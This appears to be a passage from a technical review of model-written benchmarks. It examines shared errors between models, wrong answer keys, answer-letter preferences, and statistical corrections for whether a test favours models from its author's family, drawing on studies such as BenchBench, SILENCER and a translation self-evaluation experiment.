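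Each model wrote half of its questions directly. For the other half, it first wrote a textbook-style paragraph about an invented concept and then a question on that paragraph. All 13 models then answered the resulting 8,840 questions, with the four options shuffled and without seeing the paragraphs.

Guessing would match the key 25% of the time. The models matched it on 54% of the direct questions and 86% of the questions based on a paragraph, not counting refusals. Some pairs of generator and test-taker reached 96%.

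On the direct questions, the generator and other models from its family usually did best. This pattern largely disappeared on the paragraph-based questions, where the same four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) did slightly better than the rest no matter which model had written the questions.

Zhou and colleagues looked for simple cues that could give the key away:

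- **Length.** On direct questions, the keyed option was only slightly more likely than the others to be the longest. On paragraph-based questions it was the longest more than half the time for most generators. A model that always chose the longest option would do well, but would fall far short of 86%.
- **Order.** The models could not have relied on the position of the keyed option, since the experiment shuffled the options. Restoring the original order raised the scores further, by as much as 10 points when models answered their own direct questions.
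- **Predictable wording.** Four open models rated how likely each option was as a continuation of the question, without seeing the other options. Choosing the likeliest option matched the key on about a third of the direct questions and roughly half of the others.
- **Clues that people can see.** Three AI researchers tried to guess the answers to 340 of the questions. They found some clues, such as an invented term that appeared in the question and in only one option, but scored well below all the models.

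None of these cues alone is enough to explain the scores, though a combination might explain more. The three researchers were also a very small sample, and professional exam writers might have done better.

The ability seems to come from training on general text. The base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well as the versions trained to follow instructions. Older models, including the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, did little better than chance. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the newer models' training text is responsible, but they could not test this because developers don't publish that text.

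The result does not prove that models share false beliefs. A model with a factual misconception chooses a false answer over a true one, but a question about an invented concept has no true answer, so the test-taker only has to work out which option the question's author probably had in mind. That skill helps just as much when the answer key is right, so a high match rate on invented concepts can't be used to estimate how often models match wrong keys.

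The experiment suggests a way that a test-taker could match a wrong key without sharing the generator's belief. A generator that believes its keyed option is correct may word the question and the options so that this option looks like the answer. Models can have strong preferences among options without knowing the answer. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, gave GPT-4o nine reading questions without their passages, 1,200 times each and with the options in random order. On three of the nine, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. On some questions it kept a strong preference even when Bradley removed the question and left only the options.

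The 13 models in the *Shared Imagination* experiment are now several generations old, so its percentages are out of date. More recent studies have looked at related questions without repeating its design. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on nonexistent concepts and finds that the models behave much as they do with rare real ones, which suggests that invented questions may help show how models handle obscure facts.

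*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examines cases where models writing code in the programming language Rust refer to parts of software libraries that don't exist. Of the errors involving modules, the named sections of a library, 55% appeared in more than one model's code, compared with 25% of other errors. The models had no list of options to choose from, so they are unlikely to have made the same errors by chance. Module names tend to follow conventions, which may lead models to the same guess.

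### When the models are right and the key is wrong

Every measure of shared error depends on an answer key. If a person recorded a wrong answer in the key and two models both give the right one, the calculation counts them as making the same mistake.

Bradley examined the answers of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more than 12,000 questions and up to ten options per question. On one question, all 37 models chose the same answer that was marked wrong, and on six more, 36 of them did. For six of these seven questions, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

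Such questions were rare, and wrong keys can't explain most of the overlap in Bradley's data. All 37 models missed the same 160 questions, and on those the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer varied fairly evenly from about 23%, the level expected by chance, to 100%. Every pair of models also gave the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance. The median excess was 13 standard deviations, but that figure is large mainly because there were so many questions. For a pair with the median number of shared misses, about 4,600, it equals about six percentage points. Kim and colleagues found a much larger gap, nearly 30 points, on the Hugging Face leaderboard, which also used MMLU-Pro, so the two studies disagree about how large the overlap is.

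The reasons why nearly every model missed a question were more varied in the Colombian law study. Of the ten questions that the fewest models got right, two referred to a document that the models had not seen, one was ambiguous, one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)", and one depended on a court ruling from after the models' training. In two more, the correct answer was "both" or "none", which models tend to overlook in favor of a specific option. Only this tendency is a real weakness that models might share on a sound question.

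Wrong answer keys distort the results most for strong models. Suppose that the key is wrong for 3% of the questions in a four-option test, and that two models know the right answers to all of those questions. Suppose also that their real mistakes are independent, and that when both are really wrong, they choose the same wrong option one time in three.

| Score of each model | Questions both miss | Agreement when both are wrong | CAPA |
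|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17.1% | 45% | 0.06 |
| 90% | 3.5% | 90% | 0.29 |

The two strong models appear to make nearly identical errors, although their real mistakes are unrelated. Almost all of the errors they appear to share come from the 3% of questions with wrong answer keys. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues took the recorded answers as correct, so wrong keys could explain some of their finding that more accurate models make more similar errors, though how much is unknown.

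A builder who wants to estimate the overlap in errors between a generator and its test-takers can reduce this problem by having experts check the questions that both miss. Strong models share few misses. In the example, two models that each score 90% on a test of 1,000 questions both miss only about 35 of them.

### When two models prefer the same letter

Models can also match because they favor the same answer letter when they don't know the answer, which can look like a shared misconception. Suppose two models both guess A 80% of the time and divide the rest evenly among B, C and D. If the correct answer is B, C or D and both guess wrong, they will match about 75% of the time, more than twice the chance level of one in three.

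In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) shows that a model's preference for one answer letter can affect error correlations too. A model that usually guesses A will usually be marked correct when the key is A, even if it lacks the knowledge to answer. Ali gave 24 small and medium-sized models 500 MMLU questions four times, moving each option along by one letter every time. Models that lack the knowledge should fail the same questions each time, whereas a letter preference should affect different questions as the correct answers move.

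Apart from general ability, the strongest pattern in the errors followed the letters of the answer options. Much of this pattern came from Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A 81% of the time in the original order. Option order also affects larger models. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same across the different orders on only 56% of them.

One remedy is to give each model the options in its own random order and compare the content of the answers instead of the letters. Ali used a stricter rule that counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly with the right option in each of the four positions. A model that guesses with any fixed letter preference has at most a 1 in 256 chance of passing, because the correct answer appears once at each letter and the four probabilities multiply to no more than (1/4)⁴.

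Under this rule, only a marginal pattern remained after accounting for general ability. It disappeared when Ali kept just one model from each set of close relatives, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. A few near-duplicates can therefore make a whole collection of models seem to share errors. However, the test would have missed many weaker forms of overlap, and it measured which questions the models failed, not which wrong answers they gave.

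## Testing whether a benchmark favours its author's family

A test written by one model could favor other models that share many of its errors. This favoritism should show up in the scores, so a benchmark builder can look for it there without inferring it from shared errors or knowing which answer keys are wrong.

A single test can't show whether a benchmark favours its author's family. If a GPT model comes top of a test that another GPT model wrote, it may just be the best model. The builder therefore has several generators each write a test to the same specification (topics, formats, filters and number of items). Every test-taker then takes every test, which gives a table of scores with a row for each test-taker and a column for each test. The *own-family advantage* is how much better a model scores on its own family's test than its ability and the test's difficulty predict.

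### Correcting for ability and difficulty

In this invented example, three models from different families each write a test and take all three. Scores are percentages.

| Test-taker | Test A | Test B | Test C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **82** | 76 | 70 | 76.0 |
| Model B | 74 | **80** | 68 | 74.0 |
| Model C | 70 | 68 | **72** | 70.0 |
| Average | 75.3 | 74.7 | 70.0 | 73.3 |

A model's score on its own test depends on the test's difficulty and the model's ability, as well as on any favouritism. Models A and B both score 9 points higher on their own tests than they average on the other two, and C scores only 3 points higher, but test C is the hardest of the three, which lowers C's score on it. Comparing the models on a single test doesn't account for differences in ability. On its own test, A beats the average of the other two models by 10 points, B by 8 and C by 3, but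 C is the weakest model and trails on the other tests too.

The correction removes both effects:

corrected score = score − row average − column average + overall average

Model A scores 2.7 points above the average model, and test A is 2.0 points easier than the average test. A's expected score on its own test is therefore 73.3 + 2.7 + 2.0 = 78.0, and its actual score of 82 is 4.0 points higher. The same calculation gives B an advantage of 4.7 points and C an advantage of 5.3. C is the most favoured of the three, although it has the lowest own-test score.

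These figures are a little too small, because each own-test score is also part of the averages that the formula subtracts from it. *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, 2024) proposed a measure called the *bias factor* that accounts for this. It subtracts each test's average from every score on that test, then subtracts the average of a model's results on the other tests from its result on its own. If *n* models all take one another's tests, the bias factor equals the corrected score multiplied by n/(n − 1), which here gives 6, 7 and 8 points.

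If every model has the same advantage on its own test, the bias factor recovers it exactly. If the advantages differ, a regression can estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty using only the six scores on other models' tests. In the example, the regression predicts own-test scores of 77, 73 and 63, so the advantages are 5, 7 and 9 points. All three methods put the models in the same order.

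Subtracting averages works only if a harder test lowers every model's score by the same number of points, which often isn't true. Suppose a strong and a weak model score 90% and 80% on one test, and 70% and 50% on a harder test that the strong model wrote. Subtracting averages gives the strong model a 2.5-point advantage on its own test, but this may only be because the harder test spreads the models further apart. In log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one), the gap between the models is 0.81 on the first test and 0.85 on the second, so the advantage almost disappears.

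*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used a logistic regression to study models as judges. The regression has terms for how strict each judge is, how often each model's responses fail, and whether judge and model belong to the same family. The last term showed that judges were modestly more lenient with their own family. For a model-written test, the same regression would have terms for the difficulty of each test, the ability of each test-taker, and whether the test-taker belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the test.

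Models from the same family can distort any of these calculations. If two GPT models each write a test and both do well on both tests, treating the second model's test as unrelated to the first model will hide part of the first model's advantage. It is safer to exclude models from the same family from the comparison group, or to average scores by family before applying the correction.

The correction also can't detect an advantage that all the test-takers share. If every model in the table matches the same wrong answers in the key, every score on that test rises by the same amount, and the test looks easier. An own-family advantage of zero is therefore no evidence that the key is right.

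### Telling a real advantage from luck

A generator may by chance write a few more items that suit models from its own family, and on a short test that can look like favouritism. The usual way to measure this uncertainty is to resample the items. A program draws items from each test at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until it has a new test of the original length, and then recalculates the corrected table. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval.

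When the program draws an item, it has to include every model's answer to that item, because models tend to miss the same items and drawing items separately for each model would lose that correlation. If the generator wrote several items from one document, the program should draw whole documents.

A rough formula helps in deciding how many items to write. Suppose all the models have similar accuracy *p*, each test has *N* items, and any two models have an error correlation of ρ. The standard error of one model's bias factor is then about

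√( p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) / N )

A higher error correlation reduces the uncertainty because the models share the luck of getting hard or easy items, and the correction subtracts what they share. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. For a bias factor of three points and models that score around 75%, this requires the following numbers of items:

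| Error correlation | Items per test, for one model's advantage | Items per test, for the average over five generators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,640 | 410 |
| 0.3 | 1,140 | 290 |
| 0.5 | 820 | 200 |

A builder with five generators and a few hundred items from each can therefore detect whether generators favour themselves by three points on average. Detecting a three-point advantage for one particular model takes closer to a thousand items per test. If the tests in the invented example had 200 items each and the error correlation were 0.3, each bias factor would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. Advantages of 6, 7 and 8 points would probably be real, but the order of the three models could easily be due to chance.

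Resampling items doesn't show whether other generators would have behaved in the same way. One check is to reassign the tests to the models at random and see how often the random pairings favour models on their "own" tests as much as the true pairing does. This needs enough generators, because three models and three tests can be paired in only six ways. The true pairing then has a one in six chance of looking best by luck, compared with one in 24 for four models and four tests.

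*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested whether judges preferred answers from their own families. Three models had answered the same questions. For each judge, the study took the difference between its scores for the three answers, then subtracted the difference a human rater saw and what judges from other families saw. It compared the remainders with those from 20,000 random reassignments of judges to answering models. No family showed an effect. The remainders were all within 0.035 standard deviations of zero, and random reassignment often produced larger ones.

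This design is stronger than a table of model scores because it includes human ratings. A builder could similarly compare a model's rank on the test it wrote with its rank on human-written items on the same topics.

### The first results with the bias factor

Maheshwari and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and two sizes each of Llama 3 and Mixtral. Each model wrote its own versions of six data sets after seeing a few real examples. The tasks were to work out what a user wants, find names in a text, and rate how similar two sentences are. The researchers used 200 examples per data set.

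| Model | Average bias factor |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | +0.062 |
| GPT-4o | +0.033 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.020 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | +0.016 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.016 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.035 |

These averages come from the published results for each data set. The paper gives −0.095 for Llama 3 70B, but that is the sum of its six results, not their average. The six models have an average advantage of about 0.013 on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.

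The paper concludes that only smaller models favor their own data. That is true of Mixtral, but GPT-4o has a larger bias factor than GPT-4o mini, and both Llama models do slightly worse on their own data. Even Mixtral 8x7B's advantage comes mostly from one data set of paired tweets, where its bias factor was 0.223. Without that data set, its average bias factor falls to 0.030.

With 200 examples, a single result could easily be off by several points. The comparison also included two models from each family, and the measure counted GPT-4o mini's data as another model's data when evaluating GPT-4o. This would make an advantage shared by the whole family look smaller than it is.

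### When a family writes harder tests

BenchBench is the largest of these studies. Zheng and colleagues had generators write 16,669 items for nine suites in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs, and kept 14,893 after filtering. Ten models answered items from six generators on eight of the suites. Zheng and colleagues call the family effects "typically modest in aggregate."

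Their measure is a model's accuracy on its own family's tests minus its accuracy on other families' tests, which is the first of the two raw comparisons in the invented example. It controls for differences in ability, because it compares each model only with itself, but not for differences in test difficulty. A family will look favored if its tests are easier than other families' tests and disfavored if they are harder.

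The English computer science suite shows how much this can matter. It had two extra generators, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, which also took the tests. Zheng and colleagues report how often the panel got each generator's items right, which allows an approximate correction. The last column makes this correction by subtracting how much easier or harder each family's test was than the others.

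| Family | Published gap (points) | Gap after allowing for difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.1 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Doubao | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| Llama | +1.0 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Grok | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −3.1 | +1.1 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −6.1 |

Qwen3 wrote the hardest test in the suite, and its apparent disadvantage becomes a small advantage after adjusting for test difficulty. Gemini and Llama wrote tests that were among the easiest, and their apparent advantages become disadvantages. For seven of the eight families, the adjusted gap is within about one point of zero.

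Claude remains the exception, since it got 79% of its own 243 items right, compared with 88% of other families' items. The difficulty of its test explains only about a third of the difference. A score based on 243 items has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so luck may explain some of the rest. The correction for difficulty is also approximate, because the difficulty figures cover only items that a program could mark.

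Zheng and colleagues warn that harder items can create an apparent bias, and they treat the measure as descriptive. Their results also partly reflect how the answers were judged. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked about 22% of the answers across all nine suites, so any leniency towards models in its own family would raise those models' scores.

BenchBench may have had few wrong keys for models from the author's family to match. Its filters used the panel's answers and a quality judge to remove items with ambiguous wording or incorrect keys. Two people then audited a sample of 146 items, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in 5 (3.4%). If about 3% of the keys were wrong, they could have created a gap of at most about three percentage points between equally able models.

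### Large gaps behind a small average

In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks that require outside tools, such as databases and financial data services. The models reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The closest thing to an answer key is a list of effects that a solution must produce. One model explores the tools until it achieves a goal, and another writes the list from the record of what the first model did.

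The study ran 24 models on 750 tasks and counted a task as solved only if a model succeeded three times out of three. Seventeen of the models belonged to families that had also written tasks. On average, they solved 0.5 percentage points more of their own family's tasks than of the rest, and Kamiński and colleagues conclude that there was no systematic self-preference. But four models had very large gaps:

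| Model | Own-family tasks | Solved | Other tasks solved | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | about 46 | 52.2% | 24.0% | +28.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | about 114 | 71.9% | 46.4% | +25.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 30 | 23.3% | 41.8% | −18.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | about 25 | 24.0% | 43.0% | −19.0 |

The task counts are estimates based on each model's overall score, which is a weighted average of its other two scores. The negative gaps rest on few tasks. Claude Haiku solved about 7 of its family's 30 tasks, compared with the 12 or 13 expected from its results on other tasks. MiniMax-M3 solved about 6 of 25, compared with an expected 11. Among 17 models, a couple of results like these could be partly luck, but the two positive gaps are too large for luck alone.

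The results could still reflect easy tasks rather than favoritism. Like BenchBench's measure, this one compares a model's scores on tasks written by different families without adjusting for difficulty. Models solved 39% of tasks that needed one or two linked tool calls, but only 13% of those that needed five or more. If GLM wrote mostly short tasks, all the models, including GLM-5.1, would do well on them without any favoritism.

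It should be possible to find out by checking how the other 23 models did on GLM's tasks, because Kamiński and colleagues have released the result of every run. The Qwen results already look more like a difference in difficulty. All six Qwen models faced the same Qwen-written tasks, and their gaps ranged from −7.7 to +0.2 points, as one would expect if those tasks were somewhat harder than average.

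Real favoritism could also plausibly arise here. For fairness, the benchmark replays recorded tool responses instead of calling the tools again. If a model makes a call that the exploring model never made, it gets an error, even if the call would have worked. A model that tends to approach tasks the same way as the explorer would get fewer of these errors. The designers required the explorer and the model that wrote the list of effects to come from different families, which should limit this favoritism but not prevent it.

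The average gap of +0.5 is compatible with no favoritism and with an average advantage of several points. The 17 gaps have a standard deviation of about 12 points, so a 95% confidence interval for their average runs from roughly −6 to +7. Even that interval is too narrow, because models from the same family faced the same tasks and their gaps aren't independent. The ranking barely changed when the researchers removed each model's own-family tasks, so any favoritism had little effect on it.

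### When the author's failures select the items

The bias measure for ATAD, a benchmark in which models look for the sentence or phrase that doesn't belong in a text, has the opposite problem. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol*, Yoa, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had four models each write 700 items, then gave all the items to 12 test-takers. For each test, their "Bias Index" is the average score of the models from the generator's family minus the average score of all the others. Comparing scores on the same test controls for its difficulty, but not for differences in the models' ability.

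The paper reports values between −0.57 and +2.00 and concludes that no family has an advantage, but those values don't follow from its own scores. The table below gives the published index, the value the stated formula gives for the published scores, and the corrected score for the four generators on their own tests.

| Generator | Published index | Stated formula | Corrected for ability and difficulty |
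|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.5 | +13.9 | +2.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.2 | −4.8 | −1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +2.0 | −9.1 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.6 | +4.3 | −0.7 |

The large numbers in the third column are mostly due to two test-takers. Across the four tests, Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged under 20% and Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 25%, far below nearly all the others. Their low scores pull down their families' averages on every test, which makes the GPT family look good by comparison.

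The last column leaves them out by comparing only the four generators, and corrects for both ability and difficulty. The results are small, and three of the four are negative. GPT-4o's +2.3 comes mostly from its poor score on Llama's test, where it got 44% and the other three got between 51% and 58%. Without that test, its advantage falls to 0.3 points. The paper's conclusion of little or no family advantage is therefore sounder than its index.

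ATAD selects items in a way that puts the generator at a disadvantage. One model plays three roles: a teacher that writes each problem, an orchestrator that checks it, and a student that tries to solve it. If the student succeeds, the teacher writes a harder version, and the process usually continues until the student fails. The finished test therefore contains many items that the generating model got wrong. This selection could cancel any advantage the model gets from familiar topics or shared mistakes.

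A second experiment in the paper fits this explanation. Yoa and colleagues built another test with three different models in the three roles. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the student, the model whose failures selected the items, and it scored 4.4 points lower than its average on the original four tests. Among the six other models with reported scores, the changes ranged from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 1.6. Gemini's larger fall could be luck, but a builder who selects items this way should choose a student that won't take the final test.

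Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) did take that precaution in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*. Their benchmark, first released in October 2025, measures a different sort of bias, namely whether a model treats users differently according to sex, race or religion. The model receives the same question several times with only that detail changed. For example, a user starting a company asks for a fair division of shares, and the user is a man in one version and a woman in another.

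Staab and colleagues ran a search that rewrote questions until they drew biased answers from a target model. They used six targets from different families and later evaluated nine other models. After people checked the questions, 407 remained. The researchers found no significant difference between a model's results on questions from its own family and on the rest. Grok 4, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, whose families had no part in making the questions, showed similar patterns to the other models.

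This result can't show whether GPT-5 mini's questions favor GPT models, because GPT-5 mini wrote all the questions and there are none by another author to compare them with. The families in the comparison are those of the target models, so the result suggests only that questions designed to trip up one model don't especially trip up its relatives. GPT-5 had the lowest overall bias in the study, and GPT-5 mini was also the judge. The benchmark has no answer key, so a model could not have gained by matching an incorrect key.

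None of these studies found a consistent advantage for the author's family, but only the bias factor, as published, removes the effects of both ability and difficulty. Other studies, including *SILENCER* (Yuan et al.), have found clear favouritism.

### Tests for search engines

Researchers who evaluate search engines face a similar question. Their test collections consist of queries, documents and judgments about which documents are relevant to each query. A language model can write the queries, make the judgments or do both. Many search systems also use language models to rank documents, so a collection made with a model might favor them over older systems that mainly match keywords.

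Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, found little or no bias of this kind. A later study by Rahmani and others, *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (June 2025), found that systems built on language models scored higher on model-made collections.

The fair test of favoritism is whether systems built on language models lead keyword systems by more on a model-made collection than on a human-made one. Their higher scores alone don't prove favoritism, because they are often better at search. Comparing leads is the same correction as before, applied to kinds of system instead of model families.

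Search researchers can compare language models with keyword systems, a comparison the other studies lack. When every system tested is a language model, an advantage they all share looks like an easier test. A keyword system hasn't learned the same falsehoods as a language model, so its scores can help distinguish an easier collection from one that favours language models in general.

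## Finding the cause: wrong keys, choice of topic or style

A generator can gain an advantage on its own test in three ways. The answer key may contain its mistakes, so it scores points by repeating them. It may choose topics and kinds of problem that it handles well. Or it may find the questions easier to follow because their wording is like its own. For example, a generator that confuses percentage losses with flat ones could put a wrong answer in the key, avoid percentage questions, or word them in a way that it reads correctly but other models misread.

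The cause matters because wrong keys, choice of topics and style each need a different fix. To find the cause, researchers can change the keys, the topics or the wording while keeping the other two fixed, and see how much of the advantage disappears.

### Seven generators and three swaps

In *SILENCER*, Yuan and colleagues ran such an experiment with seven generators: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek. Each used the BenchMaker method to write one test of mathematics and one of language understanding. All seven then took all of these tests, along with MATH and MMLU-Pro, two human-written tests on the same subjects.

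To compare scores across tests of different difficulty, Yuan and colleagues divide a model's score by the average score of a panel of reference models on the same test:

relative score = model's score / panel's average score

self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on the human test

Suppose a model scores 63% on the human test, where the panel averages 60%. Its relative score is 1.05. On its own test it scores 58% and the panel averages 50%, so its relative score is 1.16 and its self-bias is 0.11.

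The seven generators had an average self-bias of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On a test where the panel averages 60%, these biases equal about 6 and 3.5 percentage points.

Dividing by the panel's average, like subtracting averages, doesn't fully remove the effect of difficulty. If a harder test lowers a strong model's score from 90% to 70% and a weak model's from 80% to 50%, the strong model's relative score rises from 1.06 to 1.17 without any favouritism. This can distort the figure for any one model, but it would raise the average over seven generators only if the stronger ones tended to write the harder tests.

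A model's self-bias also looks too small if the model trained on the questions in a human test such as MATH, because its score on that test is then too high. Yuan and colleagues checked for this with ConStat, which predicts a model's score on the human test from its scores on the generated ones. Two of the seven models did significantly better than predicted in mathematics, and four did in language understanding.

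However, contamination can't have changed the two averages. The seven generators also formed the panel, so their relative scores on the human test average exactly 1, whatever they trained on. Contamination makes some models look less biased and others more biased, by amounts that cancel out.

Yuan and colleagues then measured each possible cause separately. Each row of the table shows who supplied the questions, wording and keys, and how much better the generator's relative score was than on the unaltered human test.

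| Cause | Questions | Wording | Keys | Mathematics | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | human | generator | human | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Topic | generator | o3-mini | o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong keys | human | human | generator | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Sum of the three | | | | 0.137 | 0.068 |
| Full self-bias | generator | generator | generator | 0.103 | 0.058 |

They conclude that wrong keys contribute the most, 67% in mathematics and 80% in language understanding.

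### How far to trust the attribution

These percentages are shares of the sum of the three parts. That sum exceeds the self-bias it is supposed to explain by a third in mathematics and by almost a fifth in language understanding. The parts come from different sets of questions, so there is no reason to expect them to add up to the self-bias.

The design of the experiment on keys also nearly guarantees its result. The generator answers the human-written questions, its answers become the key, and it then answers the same questions again. A model that is right 70% of the time but repeats its answer 90% of the time would score 90% on its own key. As the proof about self-written keys showed, models on average do at least as well with their own keys as with a pool's.

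In that example, 30% of the keys would be wrong. In the mathematics tests that the generators wrote, o3-mini rejected about 12%. If the generators got more than 12% of the human questions wrong, the experiment overstates the effect of wrong keys in a real test.

Another weakness of the topic experiment is that o3-mini, rather than human annotators, reworded and answered the generators' questions. Yuan and colleagues considered manual annotation impractical at this scale. OpenAI made o3-mini and two of the seven generators. Any mistakes o3-mini shares with GPT-4o would look like an advantage from GPT-4o's choice of topics.

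The same data allow a better comparison, between the topic experiment and the full test, which use the same generators' questions and differ only in who worded them and who supplied the keys. When o3-mini did both, self-bias fell from 0.103 to 0.025 in mathematics and from 0.058 to 0.008 in language understanding. If o3-mini's answers were mostly right, wording and keys together account for about 76% of self-bias in mathematics and 87% in language understanding. Subtracting the style effect measured on human questions leaves about 56% and 76% for the keys. Wrong keys are still the largest cause on this estimate, though in mathematics by a smaller margin than in the published figures.

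Wrong keys were also common enough to have this effect. Suppose a generator matches 80% of its own wrong keys and other models match 30%. With 12% of keys wrong, the generator gains 6 points over the other models, which is about the whole self-bias in mathematics if the panel averages 60%. But Yuan and colleagues didn't report matching rates, so the 80% and 30% are only plausible values.

### What the repairs removed

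Yuan and colleagues also tried to repair the tests, which is another way to check the explanation. They widened the choice of topics by having each generator draw on the topic lists of all the others. They varied the style by having the generators reword one another's questions. To improve the keys, they had each generator reconsider its own key after seeing the other models' answers and reasoning. The table shows the average self-bias after each repair. The starting values differ from the earlier ones because these experiments used panels drawn from 16 models.

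| Repair | Mathematics | Language | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Shared topic lists | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Rewording | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.111 |
| Reconsidered keys | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| All three, tests mixed | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| All three, tests mixed with weights | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

In mathematics, rewording cut self-bias from 0.1205 to 0.1074, while repairing wrong keys cut it only to 0.1109. This is unexpected if wrong keys cause two thirds of the self-bias in that subject. In the other two subjects, repairing the keys helped most.

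The result in mathematics doesn't refute the attribution, because the repair left most of the wrong keys in place. With all three repairs, o3-mini accepted 89.2% of the keys, up from 87.7%, so only about an eighth of the wrong keys were removed. If two thirds of the self-bias came from wrong keys, removing an eighth of them would reduce it by about 8%, as observed. The match could be chance. A generator that changes its key after seeing other models' answers may also be less likely to repeat the new key when it takes the test, even if the new key is still wrong.

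A comparison of two test-writing methods is harder to reconcile with the attribution. AttrPrompt, an older method, picks topics much as BenchMaker does but doesn't check the keys. In the BenchMaker paper, Yuan and colleagues had a judge model rate whether each mathematics item was sound and correctly keyed, on a scale where the human test scores 1. GPT-4o mini's items scored 0.61 with AttrPrompt and 0.93 with BenchMaker. Yet in *SILENCER*, average self-bias in mathematics was 0.143 with AttrPrompt and 0.121 with BenchMaker, and on common-sense questions the two methods were about equal.

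A possible explanation is that BenchMaker's self-check mainly removes slips, which the generator would not have repeated when it took the test, and leaves the generator's stable mistakes in place. No experiment has tested this.

Some faulty items survived. Yuan and colleagues checked 80 BenchMaker items by hand and found three with wrong keys and three with no correct option. They also derived a formula for how much to trust the ranking of two models on such a test. The share of faulty items cancels out of this formula only because they assume that both models do equally well on those items, an assumption that shared errors violate.

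Mixing the tests reduced self-bias far more than any repair did. Over all subjects and both methods, the full procedure reduced it from 0.113 to about 0.01. Most of that reduction is dilution, because each mixed test combined questions from three to seven generators, and each generator had written only part of it. If every number from three to seven was equally common, a generator wrote 22% of the test on average, and 22% of 0.100 is 0.022, which matches the value in the table. Mixing doesn't correct any wrong keys, and its success is not evidence of what causes the favouritism.

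### Favouritism without an answer key

Wrong keys can't be the only cause, because models also favour themselves on tests that have no keys. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues showed this for translation in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 short texts in each of four languages with relatively little text online: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English. The model that wrote the texts rated the translations from 1 to 6, without a reference translation.

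Xu and colleagues converted the ratings for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best, and averaged the ranks. Each column shows the ranking from one model's benchmark.

| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.22** | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | **1.22** | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | **1.12** |

Every model came first on its own benchmark. Xu and colleagues measure self-bias as a model's average rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two, so a negative number means the model ranks better on its own. Self-bias was −0.26 for Gemini, −0.29 for GPT and −0.55 for Claude.

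This measure has no independent standard of quality. *Play Favorites* (2025), a paper on models as graders, warns that a grader may prefer its own answers because they are better. Differences in quality can't explain the whole table, since three models can't all be the best translator, unless each one translates its own texts best. But the measure does exaggerate how much each model favours itself. GPT's benchmark favours GPT and so pushes Gemini down, which makes Gemini's place on its own benchmark look more inflated than it is. If all three models favour themselves equally, the measure is one and a half times the true shift.

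### Test texts and graders

A model that writes the texts and grades the translations can favour itself in both steps. To isolate the effect of the texts, Xu and colleagues replaced the grader with MetricX-QE, a separate program that estimates translation quality. To isolate the effect of the grader, they had the models rate translations of human-written texts from FLORES-200, a public collection.

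| Texts | Grader | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the model's own | MetricX-QE | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| human-written | the model itself | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| the model's own | the model itself | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

The first row matters most for model-written tests because the texts alone gave their author an advantage. There was no wrong key to match and no biased grader.

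Xu and colleagues conclude that the two effects compound, because the bias is significantly larger in the last row than in the first for all three models. For Gemini and GPT, however, the bias is smaller in the last row than in the second. The results for these two models therefore don't show that a biased grader becomes more biased when it also writes the texts, although the two rows use different texts and so aren't strictly comparable.

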